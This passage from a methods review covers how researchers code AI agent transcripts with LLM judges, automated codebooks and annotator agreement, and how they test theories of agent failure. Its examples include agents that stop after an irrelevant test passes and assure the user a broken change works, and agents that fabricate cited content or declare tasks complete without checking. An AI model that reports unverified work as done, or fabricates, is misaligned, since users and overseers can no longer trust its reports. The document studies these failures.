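Researchers can have people correct the judge's labels instead of its totals, as Zhao and colleagues did for their 1,794 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two annotators checked each draft against the complete run. Agreement between the annotators, measured on the 1,184 failed runs, ranged from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94.

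Because both annotators started from the same draft, some of this agreement may come from the draft. Suppose two people working unaided would agree on 70% of runs, with 25% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.60. Now suppose both get the same draft, and each independently accepts it without checking in half the runs. Both accept it in a quarter of the runs, where they are certain to agree. If they still agree on 70% of the rest, kappa rises to 0.70, even though neither has become a better coder. If each accepts the draft in 80% of the runs, kappa reaches 0.86.

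Nothing suggests that Zhao and colleagues' annotators were so careless, but their kappa would look much the same if they had been. A shared draft doesn't guarantee agreement, either. *BenchTrace* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same rule-based draft for each agent episode, but their kappa for the failure mode was only 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks, and human experts had to settle the conflicts. People who are tired after forty transcripts may rely on a draft more than these models did.

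Researchers can measure the draft's effect with little work by withholding it for 50 randomly chosen runs and comparing the kappas with and without it. They can also plant errors in a few drafts to see how many the annotators catch, and publish the share of draft labels that annotators changed. Omissions need separate attention because a missing label gives annotators nothing to check. Huang and colleagues' auditors had trouble spotting them, and most of the extra errors they found were each noticed by only one auditor.

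Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, separated the two kinds of agreement. They classified 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, using 65 failure types. These are failure reports rather than transcripts, but the coding problem is similar. Agreement in the pilot was only about 0.3 to 0.4, mostly because the boundaries between types were unclear, so they rewrote the rules and froze the protocol. One person then coded the records, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as a second reviewer. Afterwards, a second person who hadn't seen any earlier labels coded a sample.

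| Kappa for the failure type | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| First person and model, full set | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| First and second person, sample | 0.72 | 0.65 |

On GitHub failures, the first person agreed noticeably more with the model than with the second person. One reason may be that the sample of 150 was harder than the full set. Another likely reason is that the model's suggestions served as candidate labels during coding, so the first person's labels weren't fully independent of the model. A reader who saw only the human–model figure of 0.81 would overestimate how well another researcher could apply the codebook. Li and colleagues avoid this by calling the human–model figures auxiliary evidence.

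### Judges that disagree with each other

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b) the same failed answers, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had failed but differed considerably on why. In one case, an agent apologised and said its tools couldn't determine which country a politician came from. One judge classified this as an empty prediction and another as a wrong fact.

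Ma and colleagues conclude that such attribution is subjective and unstable. In this example, the codebook is at least as likely to be the problem as the model. The agent declined to answer, and the codebook had no category for that. The reply also wasn't empty and stated no wrong fact. Two people would probably have disagreed as well. When judges disagree, researchers should check which lines and which rule each one relied on before blaming the model, as they would with human coders.

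Some errors occurred because the judges saw the final response but not the runtime signals, so they struggled to recognise crashes and timeouts. In one kind of failure, a system kept producing the right answer and rejecting it until time ran out. A judge that found the answer in the history could mark this as a success. Recording the timeout in a log field would help prevent this error, but using a better model wouldn't help much.

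Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had models and people classify what later became of research questions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, but each agreed with the human team at only 0.21, slightly below the much older GPT-4.1. The people agreed with one another at 0.17, so there was no reliable standard to compare the models with. The paper proposes requiring adequate agreement between people before testing any judge, which is good advice for coding transcripts too.

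### When the judge and the agent are related

Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. In failure coding, this bias would probably appear as lower sensitivity to failures in those models' transcripts. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 30% of every agent's runs, and a judge with a specificity of 0.95 catches 77% of the cases in other companies' agents but only 67% in agents from its own model family. It will report rates of 27% and 24% respectively. Collecting more runs would make this false difference look more certain.

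The size of the effect on agent transcripts is not well established. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of invented Korean words, found that Claude Opus 5 scored words coined by Claude models four points higher than GPT-5.6 did. That gap was within the ordinary disagreement between the two judges, and Opus 5 might give higher scores to every model's words. The researchers still used a GPT model to judge Claude's outputs in the main evaluation. This precaution is easy to take, but it means that different judges score different agents.

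A better check is to have two judges from different companies label the same runs from several model families. If judge A flags fewer runs than judge B by a similar margin in every family, it is just stricter about what counts. If the gap is wider for models from A's own family, that suggests favouritism. Human labels for each family can then show which judge is wrong. Shi and colleagues used Gemini to label runs by Gemini, Claude and GPT models, and a single kappa for all of them can't rule out uneven errors across families. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Claude drafted labels for Claude Sonnet 4 as well as for its competitors. Simple leniency towards Claude seems unlikely, since the final labels attributed more of Claude's failures than of Gemini's to ignored or misread information. But Claude might also find such lapses easier to spot in reasoning that resembles its own.

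### When to label again

A judge's validation applies to one combination of model, prompt, codebook and type of transcript.

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New judge model, prompt or examples | Run the new judge on the human-labelled test set. Relabel every run that enters a comparison. |
| New definition for a category | Have people relabel the test set for that category and its neighbours, then rerun the judge on both for all runs. |
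| New category | Search the old runs for it, and recheck the categories that used to absorb such cases. |
| New agent, scaffold or kind of task | Have people label a sample of the new runs. The old labels can stay. |

When the definition of one category changes, neighbouring categories need checking too, because runs may move between them. If the team decides that rereading a file doesn't count as a check, some runs move from "accepts weak confirmation" to "submits without checking". Li and colleagues went back over their earlier records every time they added, merged, split or renamed a category. Even a new name can affect the coding, because the judge reads it along with the definition.

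The judge can also change without the researcher doing anything. Li and colleagues reached DeepSeek-V3.1 through an interface called "deepseek-chat", and a provider can put a different model behind a general name like that. They recorded the date of access, so readers can at least identify the model. In a long-running study, researchers can also resubmit the same fifty or so transcripts with each new batch. If the labels on those transcripts change more than they do between two runs on the same day, the researchers should validate the judge again before adding the new batch to the old counts.

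## Having language models build the codebook

The judge models in the previous section applied codebooks that people had written. Models can also write the codebook. AutoTraceGT, the automated pipeline from Lu and colleagues, produces one at a cost of $0.74 to $1.91 with GPT-5-mini. But the model then also determines which behaviours get named, and readers can't tell from the codebook which ones it left out.

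### How AutoTraceGT works

The pipeline divides grounded theory into four jobs and gives each one to a language model with its own prompt.

In open coding, the model reads one transcript and writes a record for each incident. A record has a code of two to five words, a span of step numbers and a short verbatim quote. For the date-parser run, one record might have the code "accepts unrelated confirmation", steps 9–10 and the quote "Tests pass, so the fix works." The code has to name a kind of behaviour. For a system that requests the same directory three times, the prompt gives "requests directory listing repeatedly" as a bad code and "re-examines same ground without advancing" as a good one. The model also writes a memo for each code and lists the steps it skipped. It must not use technical terms such as "hallucination". This ban keeps out some ready-made explanations, but it doesn't cover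 words that imply a motive.

Axial coding starts once a batch of 30 transcripts has been coded. The model groups the codes into categories, defines each category, and proposes relations between them. It labels codes that fit no category "underdeveloped" and sets them aside. At this stage the model also has each run's outcome, and it notes whether each category occurs in failures, successes or both. The outcomes help to explain failure, but they could also lead the model to read ordinary steps in failed runs as mistakes.

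A codebook manager then does the constant comparison. For each category from the new batch, it can add the category, merge it into an existing one, split a category, or flag it. It is instructed to merge whenever it finds a compatible category, and it records a reason for every decision. The pipeline keeps drawing batches until additions make up less than 20% of the manager's actions in two consecutive rounds.

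Finally, in theoretical coding, the model reads the finished codebook and the manager's log, chooses a core category, and arranges the others around it as conditions, strategies and consequences. For ALFWorld, the simulated household, the core category was "feedback-decoupled control", meaning that the agent keeps acting without taking in how the environment responds. Lu and colleagues also derive theories for three other benchmarks and use the codebooks to predict failures. The model works only from the codebook and the log, whereas a human theorist would go back to the transcripts, so a bad merge carries over into the theory.

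### What the stopping rule shows

Lu and colleagues tested the pipeline on six datasets with more than 7,500 transcripts, by their count (the corpora they list add up to 6,180), but it built each codebook from far fewer. With GPT-5-mini, the pipeline stopped after three batches on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, four on the web-browsing dataset Go-Browse and six on SWE-agent, or 90 to 180 transcripts. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has a 40% chance of not appearing in 90 random transcripts and a 16% chance of not appearing in 180. The pipeline therefore has little advantage over a patient human team for rare behaviours unless someone makes it process more transcripts.

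The 20% threshold is also lenient. If three of the manager's 20 actions in a round are additions, they satisfy the rule, even though ten more rounds at that rate would add 30 categories. The share of additions was usually lower by the end, with a median of 5.6% and a maximum of 16.7% across 12 SWE-agent runs. But when Lu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10%, GPT-4.1-mini needed seven more batches on average, or 210 more transcripts.

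A more basic worry is that the manager's instructions could create the appearance of saturation, because they discourage additions and the stopping rule counts additions. To test this, Lu and colleagues reran the later stages on SWE-agent with a prompt that treated adding and merging evenly. The average share of additions hardly changed (12.9% instead of 12.5%) and the run still met the stopping rule, but the codebook ended up with 26 categories instead of 20. In this one test, the merge-first instruction affected how fine the categories were but didn't create the appearance of saturation by itself.

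Merging categories can hide useful distinctions. In the log of another SWE-agent codebook, the category "edit application errors" began with 9 supporting codes and grew to 84 as the manager merged ten proposed categories into it over ten versions. It now covers both edits that break the syntax and edits to the wrong file. An agent that breaks the syntax may have found the right place to edit, while one that edits the wrong file has not. A developer would repair these errors differently, which is a good reason to separate them, but each merge brought the pipeline closer to meeting its definition of saturation.

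The rule shows that this manager has mostly stopped adding categories at the level of detail it tends to use. It doesn't show that the existing categories are well developed, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion isn't identical to saturation in the methodological sense.

### Stable codebooks and shared blind spots

We would learn little about the agents if the categories came from chance or from the model's habits. Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT three times, on separate transcripts, for each of 12 combinations of dataset and model. They then measured how similar the codebooks were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Codebooks from the same combination had a median similarity of 0.929, compared with 0.791 for codebooks from different combinations. Every combination averaged above 0.901, a level that only 5% of pairs from different combinations exceeded.

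This is good evidence that reruns produce broadly the same codebook, but the measure is coarse. It compares the average meaning of all the categories, so adding or removing individual ones can have little effect on the score. The 26-category codebook from the merging test had a similarity of 0.957 to the 20-category original, which is higher than the average for ordinary reruns.

A second test compared codebooks that different models wrote for the same dataset. These covered one another's categories better than codebooks for different datasets did, even when the same model wrote the codebooks for different datasets. The overlap was also greater than Lu and colleagues found after shuffling the dataset labels 1,000 times. So the models aren't simply listing the same failures for every task.

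Neither test can detect a behaviour that all the models overlook. If none of them notices, for example, that agents stop reading long error messages halfway, every codebook will omit it and the similarity scores will stay high. The risk is greater because all four models in these tests belong to the GPT family. Lu and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-agent. It met the stopping rule too, but with a median of 11 categories, and they don't report how much its codebooks overlapped with the others. They acknowledge that the models may share biases.

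### Coverage of human taxonomies

Lu and colleagues compared codebooks built by GPT-5-mini with failure types that experts had listed in an earlier project. The codebooks came from 200 failed runs on ALFWorld, the research questions in GAIA, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. GPT-5 judged which categories matched. In the table, recall is the share of human categories that the codebook covered, and precision is the share of the codebook's categories that matched a human one.

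| Benchmark | Categories: human / AutoTraceGT | Recall | Precision | Recall from a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15 / 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| GAIA | 11 / 17 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| WebShop | 10 / 13 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 63.6% |

These figures are best treated as approximate, because five of the six AutoTraceGT figures are impossible given the category counts beside them. For example, with 15 human categories, recall could be 73.3% or 80%, but not 75%.

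The last column shows a simpler method: the same model read as many transcripts as fit in its context window and wrote a codebook in a single pass. AutoTraceGT covered more of the human categories every time. Part of its advantage may come from having more categories, since a longer list has more chances to match. On ALFWorld, AutoTraceGT produced twice as many categories as the single pass, and its precision was below the single pass's 70%.

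The judge seems reasonably sound. Two graduate students labelled 100 pairs of categories without seeing its decisions. Their kappa was 0.74 with each other, and 0.66 and 0.76 with the judge. Both students disagreed with the judge on eight pairs, and in seven of those they saw a match that it had rejected, so it probably understates the coverage.

One unmatched category from WebShop is "mode oscillation without synthesis", in which the agent switches rapidly between paging through results and resetting the search, without using what it saw to choose a new tactic. The human taxonomy has only a general label for inefficient plans, which groups this behaviour with other kinds of waste that need different fixes. The same two students reviewed all 17 unmatched categories and agreed that 14 were failures. They judged all 17 to be real behaviours, so low precision doesn't mean that the extra categories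 were invented.

### Five model coders with human experts

DEFT, the failure taxonomy in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, involved people much earlier. It covers agents that search the web and write long reports, and is based on about 1,000 of those reports.

| | AutoTraceGT | DEFT |
|---|---|---|
| Open coding | One model for each codebook | Five models from different companies |
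| Starting concepts | None supplied | Seed concepts, partly from MAST |
| Human role | Evaluating the finished codebook | Annotating samples and revising categories in three rounds |
| Output | Categories, relations and a theory | 14 categories under three headings |

The five coders were DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Max-Preview, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each case, the model first wrote a report analysing the failure, which then served as extra material for coding. Software found concepts with similar meanings for a model to merge, and the team discarded concepts that occurred too rarely, leaving 51. Three experts then independently annotated 24 records in the first round and 54 in each of the next two, with about five hours of discussion after each round. The team arrived at 14 categories.

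Using five model families protects better against one model's habits than using four GPT models. The seed concepts and failure reports weaken this protection, though, because they give the coders things to look for and an interpretation before coding begins. Discarding rare concepts also removes the behaviours that a large corpus is most useful for finding.

The three headings are reasoning, retrieval and generation, which roughly match the early, middle and late stages of an agent's work. Anyone who knew how such agents operate could have written them without reading a transcript. The most common category, "strategic content fabrication" (19% of failures), implies a motive. A coder can tell from a report that a cited method has no support, but needs more evidence to conclude that the agent invented it as a strategy.

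The agreement figures compare human experts with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three headings, where Krippendorff's alpha averages 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for another. They don't show how well anyone can apply the 14 categories. The team also coded 36 records from those two agents, found no new categories and concluded that the taxonomy was saturated. But a failure that occurs in 5% of records would have a 16% chance of being absent from a sample of 36.

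### People and models coding the same text

Most direct comparisons of human and model open coding use interviews, surveys or chats. In *Processes Matter*, Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2025) reused the 127 messages between teachers and designers of a physics program that they had used to test their coverage measures. Four people and several systems based on GPT-4o coded the messages. The researchers merged the codes, examined a random sample of 81, and identified 20 that only people or only models had found and that would add substantially to the analysis.

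Thirteen of these concerned the content of a message, and models had found 11 of them. The other seven concerned conversational dynamics, or the part a message plays in the exchange, and people had found six. For example, a designer explained a feature for drawing circuits, and a user replied by asking for mechanics experiments. A person coded this as a change of topic without a response. No model found anything similar in 15 further runs with different models and settings, or when the researchers asked for conversational dynamics.

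Agent transcripts contain many incidents of this kind. Step 9 of the date-parser run looks fine by itself because the agent runs a test that passes, but the user had named a different test. Still, seven codes from one chat are weak evidence, and the models are old. AutoTraceGT found agents that announce a new plan and don't carry it out. Recognising this also requires connecting separate steps, so newer models can detect at least some of these patterns.

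Chen and colleagues also found that the amount of text a model codes at once affects how many codes it produces. GPT-4o produced 47 codes when it received whole conversations and 282 when it coded line by line with verb phrases. It found five codes in a five-message conversation but only nine in a 42-message one. AutoTraceGT gives its model 50 messages at a time. Lu and colleagues tested other chunk sizes but don't say whether these included single messages.

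Readers often like the codes that models produce. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) showed four experts pairs of human and model codes for 24 passages from interviews with software engineers, without saying which was which. The experts chose the model's codes 58 times out of 95, or 61%. Most of that lead came from one expert, who chose them 20 times out of 23. The other three chose them 38 times out of 72, just over half.

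The experts scored a further set of model codes lowest for balancing surface and deeper meaning (2.59 out of 4) and highest for the model's explanations of its choices (3.21). The prompt had told the model to code at the surface level, so the low score is weaker evidence of a limitation than it appears. The experts also warned that a strong explanation could make a weak code look better. The same caution applies to the audit of AutoTraceGT's 17 unmatched categories, because the students read the pipeline's memos along with the evidence.

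Results are still mixed with a newer model. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 answers from doctoral students. It used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two coders group the same pairs of answers together or apart, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The index averaged 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, but for codes it ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 across individual questions.

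Bergmann and colleagues describe this as close to human consistency, which they put at 0.68, but that figure compares each person's codes with the same person's themes. Only one person coded each question, so we can't tell from the study how closely two people would have agreed. The coders also said that the model's results reflected their own, but they made that judgment after seeing the model's results.

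Having a model revise the first set of codes can bring them closer to human ones. In *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one model codes interviews and others revise its work, each from a set perspective. For example, if an interviewee says that people in the team point fingers whenever someone finds a bug, a theory-driven reviewer might code this as "Absence of Psychological Safety", while a data-driven one might prefer "Finger-Pointing When Bugs Are Found". On one dataset, 23.6% of GPT-5's codes matched a human code before revision. This rose to 32.3% when the model revised its work without a set perspective, and to 46.9% with the best perspective.

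The standard for a match was loose, requiring a similarity in meaning of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The revised codes were also less varied. Lin and colleagues point out that a code without a human match may still be a valid reading, so revising the codes to be closer to the human list can remove something the human coders missed. For discovery, it makes sense to keep both the original and revised codes.

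### Whether interpretation can be delegated

Martinez Montes and colleagues argue that models can suggest patterns and alternative readings but don't "make meaning", which is the job of a reflective researcher. They think only someone engaged with the research can grasp tone, intention and power between people. They also worry that researchers who rely on models will spend too little time with the data to notice when an interpretation is wrong. Holton advises researchers to do their own coding because of a similar concern.

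Some of this argument depends on having human participants. A researcher who misreads an interviewee can wrong that person, and may need to share their culture or workplace to understand them. These problems are smaller when the subject is an agent that ran the wrong test. But the concern about losing touch with the data still applies in full, and it probably matters most after open coding. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) notes that open coding requires no prior knowledge of the topic, while axial coding relies on it heavily. Someone who has never debugged software may not see why a syntax slip and an edit to the wrong file belong in separate categories, and a model's log can make merging them sound sensible.

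Lu and colleagues reply that the discovered categories are "hypotheses for human review". This is a good answer for the categories on the list, because if a definition says what to look for, anyone can check it against transcripts, whether a person or a model thought of it. But a reviewer who starts from the list has nothing to check where the model missed a behaviour, so review also has to include some reading that doesn't begin with the model's codebook. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend using models only as coders who work in parallel with people.

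### What a person should check

The checks below take a few days of reading. Their order matters because someone who has seen the model's categories will find it hard to read the transcripts without applying them.

1. **Code a random sample first.** Thirty transcripts are enough to find most common behaviours. Then try to place each human code in the model's codebook, and investigate those that don't fit.
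2. **Check the evidence for each category.** A script can confirm that the quotes are real. A person should then read the surrounding steps for several incidents per category, before reading the model's memo.
3. **Read the merge log, starting with the largest categories.** If two merged proposals would need different repairs, separate them again.
4. **Look through what the pipeline left out.** AutoTraceGT lists skipped steps and underdeveloped codes. A pipeline that discards rare codes should save them too, because a single deleted database may be the most important incident in the corpus.
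5. **Compare categories with both outcomes.** Where the model says that a behaviour occurs only in failures, search the successful runs for it.
6. **Repeat the process with a model from another company.** Compare the two codebooks category by category, since an overall similarity score can hide a missing one.

After these corrections, the codebook still needs the same frozen-codebook test as one written by people.

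## From categories to a theory of behaviour, and how to test it

A researcher can use a tested codebook to report how often agents accept weak confirmation, but needs a theory to explain why they do. A theory links a behaviour to the conditions that produce it and to its consequences, and new runs could prove it wrong.

### What a taxonomy leaves open

Pi and colleagues classify studies by how far they interpret the text and what structure they claim. They place MAST among the categorical studies and call its structure a static taxonomy because its failure modes summarise patterns in the transcripts without explaining them. Cemri and colleagues offer explanations alongside the taxonomy. For example, they suggest that communication between agents breaks down because agents fail to model what the others need to know. But an instruction to keep messages short could produce the same count of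 withheld information, so the taxonomy can't show which explanation is right.

The table applies Pi and colleagues' four kinds of structure to the date-parser example.

| Structure | Example of a claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Accepting weak confirmation is different from submitting without checking | Coders can't tell the two apart |
| Timeline | Agents guess, edit, run a test and commit, in that order | Most runs follow a different order |
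| Causes | A passing test leads the agent to stop checking, even if the test is irrelevant | The agent stops just as often when the test fails |
| Feedback | Each weak pass the agent accepts makes it less likely to check its next change | The rate of checking stays level through long runs |

Analysts can easily turn a timeline into a causal claim by drawing an arrow between two categories without deciding whether it means "then" or "leads to". Causes and feedback are also hard to tell apart. Pi and colleagues list two grounded-theory studies, one of athletes' life skills and one of the Covid-19 crisis, as examples of both. A causal claim is usually enough for a developer, who wants to know what to change.

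### Writing out one theory

"Accepts weak confirmation" is a good candidate for the core category in the date-parser run because it connects the earlier guesses, which the irrelevant test left standing, to the false report at the end. A first draft of the theory might be:

*While its checks return errors, an agent keeps working on a change. Once a check passes, it stops and delivers the change, even if the check could not have detected a fault. Wrong changes then reach the user with an assurance that they work.*

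The memos below show how the draft might develop. The date-parser run and Runs B and C are invented, but the Django run is a real one described by Gao and colleagues.

| Memo | What the coder saw | Effect on the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date-parser run: the agent corrects the mistakes that cause errors at steps 1 and 6, but commits after an irrelevant test passes | First draft |
| 2 | Run B, same task: the currency tests fail. The agent sees that the failure has nothing to do with dates and runs the date tests | None, since the draft predicts this |
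| 3 | Django run: the agent can't run a suitable check, acknowledges this and submits anyway | Limit the theory to runs in which the agent has a suitable check available |
| 4 | Run C: the currency tests pass, but the project's instructions require the full test suite before a commit. The agent runs it and finds the fault | Add a condition: nothing obliges the agent to run another check |

The Django run is a negative case, one that the draft theory rules out. According to the draft, the agent should have kept working until a check passed, but it stopped without a passing check. The coder should keep such cases and revise the theory to account for them. But a theory with too many exceptions fits only the runs it was built from, as does a codebook with too many special rules, so the coder should test the revised theory on new runs.

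The coder also needs a rival explanation. In the date-parser run, the agent may have lost track of which test the user named and run the wrong file by mistake, in which case a pass would have been a sensible reason to stop. Run B would be some evidence against this, because an agent that had lost track would probably have started repairing the currency code. A more direct test would be to repeat the name of the test file just before the agent tests its change. If the false confirmations mostly disappear, the rival explanation is probably right, and the developer should work on helping the agent keep track of instructions. If the agent still runs an easier test and stops, the theory becomes more plausible.

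Before reading new runs, the coder should write down a numerical prediction. For example, the coder might predict that agents will go on to run a relevant check in at most a third of runs where an irrelevant check passed, and in at least two-thirds of runs where one failed. Similar rates in both situations would count against the theory. Without such numbers, the coder could treat almost any difference as support.

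### Counting in successes as well as failures

A quick first check is to compare how often a behaviour occurs in failed and successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses MAST's categories to do this for agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. The table shows its figures for incorrect verification. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, assuming that half of each model's runs fail.

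| Model | Failed runs with the code | Successful runs with the code | Chance of failure with the code | Chance of failure without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% | 83% | 28% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% | 66% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 65% | 11% |

For Gemini, incorrect verification is a strong sign that a run will fail, although many runs fail without it. It is a weaker sign for GPT-OSS, which verifies incorrectly in half of its successful runs, but a GPT-OSS run without it will probably succeed. Someone who had read only the failures would have missed this difference and concluded that incorrect verification mattered most for GPT-OSS.

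They would also have picked the wrong priority for Gemini. Step repetition occurs in 71% of its failed runs, slightly more often than incorrect verification. But it also occurs in 59% of successful runs, so preventing it probably wouldn't help much. Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem.

Part of the gap for incorrect verification may come from its definition. Jha and colleagues describe it as incorrectly validating erroneous output, and a run that ends with the right diagnosis usually contains less erroneous output to validate. A fair comparison needs categories whose definitions don't depend on whether the result was right. "Accepts weak confirmation" is one, because a check that couldn't have detected a fault is weak even if the change happens to be correct.

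Another reason for caution with this paper is that the overall percentages Jha and colleagues give for their own runs probably come from the MAST paper. They match Cemri and colleagues' figures for all 14 failure modes, apart from rounding. The comparison of failures and successes appears in separate charts and doesn't rely on those percentages.

Some theories are based only on failed runs, which are all that Lu and colleagues gave AutoTraceGT for ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop. The core categories for GAIA and WebShop, "persistent repetition without adaptation" and "ritualized non-diagnostic search", describe much the same behaviour as ALFWorld's "feedback-decoupled control". Experts who had studied the same failures earlier described a cascade in which early errors distort later planning. Lu and colleagues regard the similarity between the two accounts as cross-validation. It is reasonable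 evidence that the pattern is common in failures, but without successful runs nobody can tell whether it is rarer in successes.

Even a large difference between successes and failures doesn't establish a cause. For example, a hard task may make the agent fail and also leave it without a good way to check its work. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes most of the effect of task difficulty.

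### AutoTraceGT's theories and the regression behind them

For three other datasets, Lu and colleagues had both successful and failed runs. The prompt for the pipeline's final stage calls for a theory specific enough that a new run could contradict it, and a list of contradictions the theory can't yet explain. Lu and colleagues present one theory from each dataset and support it with a regression, in which positive coefficients are associated with failure and negative ones with success.

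| Dataset | Theory | Goes with success | Goes with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Agents succeed when they reproduce a bug and trace it to specific code before editing | Builds a minimal reproducer after exploring the code (−1.82) | Uses a sweeping workaround (+4.10) |
| Go-Browse | Agents fail when they declare a web task complete without verifying the result of their actions | Clicks a visible control (−2.59) | Clicks a control and closes without verification (+3.28) |
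| τ-bench | Agents succeed when they settle the customer's identity, records and payment before acting irreversibly | Acts after getting consent and reconciling the records (−0.99) | Finds a payment error late and escalates (+1.64) |

For the regression, a language model marked whether each category occurred in a run and whether related categories occurred together. The coefficients show how each feature is associated with failure when the other features stay the same. If this is a logistic regression, the usual kind for a yes-or-no outcome, the coefficient of −2.59 means that the odds of failure are about 0.08 times as high when the agent clicks a visible control, and the coefficient of +3.28 means that they are about 27 times as high when its feature is present.

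These two coefficients have to be added together, because a run in which the agent clicks and then closes without verification has both features. Their sum is +0.69, which only doubles the odds. The full effect also depends on the coefficient for closing without verification by itself, which isn't among the six that Lu and colleagues highlight. The Go-Browse result fits their theory, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

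The features also leave out the order of events, which is central to all three theories. Lu and colleagues define a paired feature as two categories appearing in the same run, so a reproducer that an agent built after its edit could count the same as one it built before.

The τ-bench feature for failure, escalating to a human, comes close to describing the outcome itself, because an agent that escalates has often given up on the task.

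The regressions aren't independent tests either. Lu and colleagues fitted them to runs from the training set, which also produced the codebooks, and don't report how well they fit new runs. Each regression had between 30 and 68 features, so some would correlate with the outcome by chance. For τ-bench, they list two regressions without explaining the difference. The one on 170 runs explains far more of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.62) than the one on 792 runs (0.11), as you would expect if the regression on fewer runs were fitting noise. They say the SWE-agent regression used a balanced set of 396 runs, but that corpus has only 167 successes, enough for an even split of at most 334.

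Lu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the coding agents had access to the outcomes. In an appendix on prediction, they write that no coding agent ever saw them, but their prompt for axial coding includes each run's status. They may have hidden the status only for the prediction experiment. If the model did have the status, it probably favoured categories that separate failures from successes, and the regression would then partly measure that choice.

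### Predicting the outcome of new runs

Testing a theory on runs that its author never saw removes much of this circularity. Lu and colleagues built codebooks and trained classifiers on one set of runs, then used the first half of each run in a separate set to predict whether it would fail. The table shows the results with GPT-5-mini. Each result is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run. Guessing would give 0.50.

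| Basis of the forecast | τ-bench | Go-Browse | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's direct judgement, given a few examples | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| A codebook from a simple prompt with example runs | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| AutoTraceGT's codebook | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Both codebooks together | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Ten clusters of runs with similar text | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

On τ-bench, AutoTraceGT's codebook alone gave worse forecasts than the simpler codebook with all four models that Lu and colleagues tried. Using both codebooks usually improved the forecast, which suggests that they capture partly different behaviour.

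The last row shows why a good forecast is weak evidence for an explanation. Software sorted the runs into ten groups by the similarity of their text, without naming any behaviour. Forecasts from these groups matched AutoTraceGT's on SWE-agent and beat them on τ-bench. The groups may have separated easy tasks from hard ones, and behavioural categories can do the same. Run length could also improve the forecasts, because a longer first half gives every category more chances to appear, and nobody can identify the halfway point until the run is over.

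This experiment also tests the codebooks more than the theories. The Go-Browse theory concerns what an agent does just before it declares a task complete, which will rarely be in the first half of a run. To test it directly, a researcher could collect new runs in which the agent clicks something and later declares the task complete, then compare the outcomes of runs with and without a verification step between the two. A clear difference would show that the pattern holds beyond the original runs. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the runs without verification would have succeeded if it had been added.

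### Changing one condition and rerunning

To find out whether a condition causes a behaviour, the researcher must change only that condition. For the date-parser theory, they could make the currency tests fail with an error message that doesn't mention dates. Suppose they collect 20 runs of each version in which the agent starts with the currency tests. If the agent then runs the date tests in 4 of 20 runs after a pass and 15 of 20 after a failure, the difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 29 to 81. That would be good evidence that the pass itself makes this agent less likely to check further on this task, though it wouldn't show why.

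One rerun isn't enough, because outcomes vary even when the setup stays the same. In Jha and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash found the right diagnosis at least once in 89% of scenarios, but in every run in only 51%.

Jha and colleagues used this kind of test on a theory of path dependence, which holds that an agent's early wrong beliefs survive later evidence. They moved the paths from symptoms to root causes to the start of the investigation, without adding new information. The share of scenarios that agents solved in most of their runs rose by 14–70%, depending on the model.

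Order clearly matters, but the result is weaker evidence that persistent beliefs are the reason. The researchers knew the answer when they chose the order, so the order pointed towards the cause. A more direct route also leaves more of the model's context free. A misleading order would be a useful comparison, because if early beliefs persist, agents that first see evidence for a particular wrong cause should settle on that cause.

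A change that has no effect can also rule out an explanation. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, which imitates a software company, to build a word game with a new five-letter word every day, but its program used a fixed list. When they explicitly told it not to use a fixed word bank, it still produced one, along with new errors. A vague prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation. Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to the system's design, though a limitation of the underlying model would explain it equally well.

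### Resuming a run from an edited step

When an agent reruns a task from the start, its earlier steps vary too. To avoid this, a researcher can keep the transcript up to a chosen step, edit that step and let the agent continue. Cemri and colleagues mention AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers steer teams of agents by editing their message histories.

In the date-parser run, the researcher would keep steps 1–8, replace "4 passed" at step 9 with a failure, and resume the original and edited versions 20 times each. Both versions have the same history up to that output, so any difference beyond chance comes from the edit, which makes this test the most precise one here for isolating a cause.

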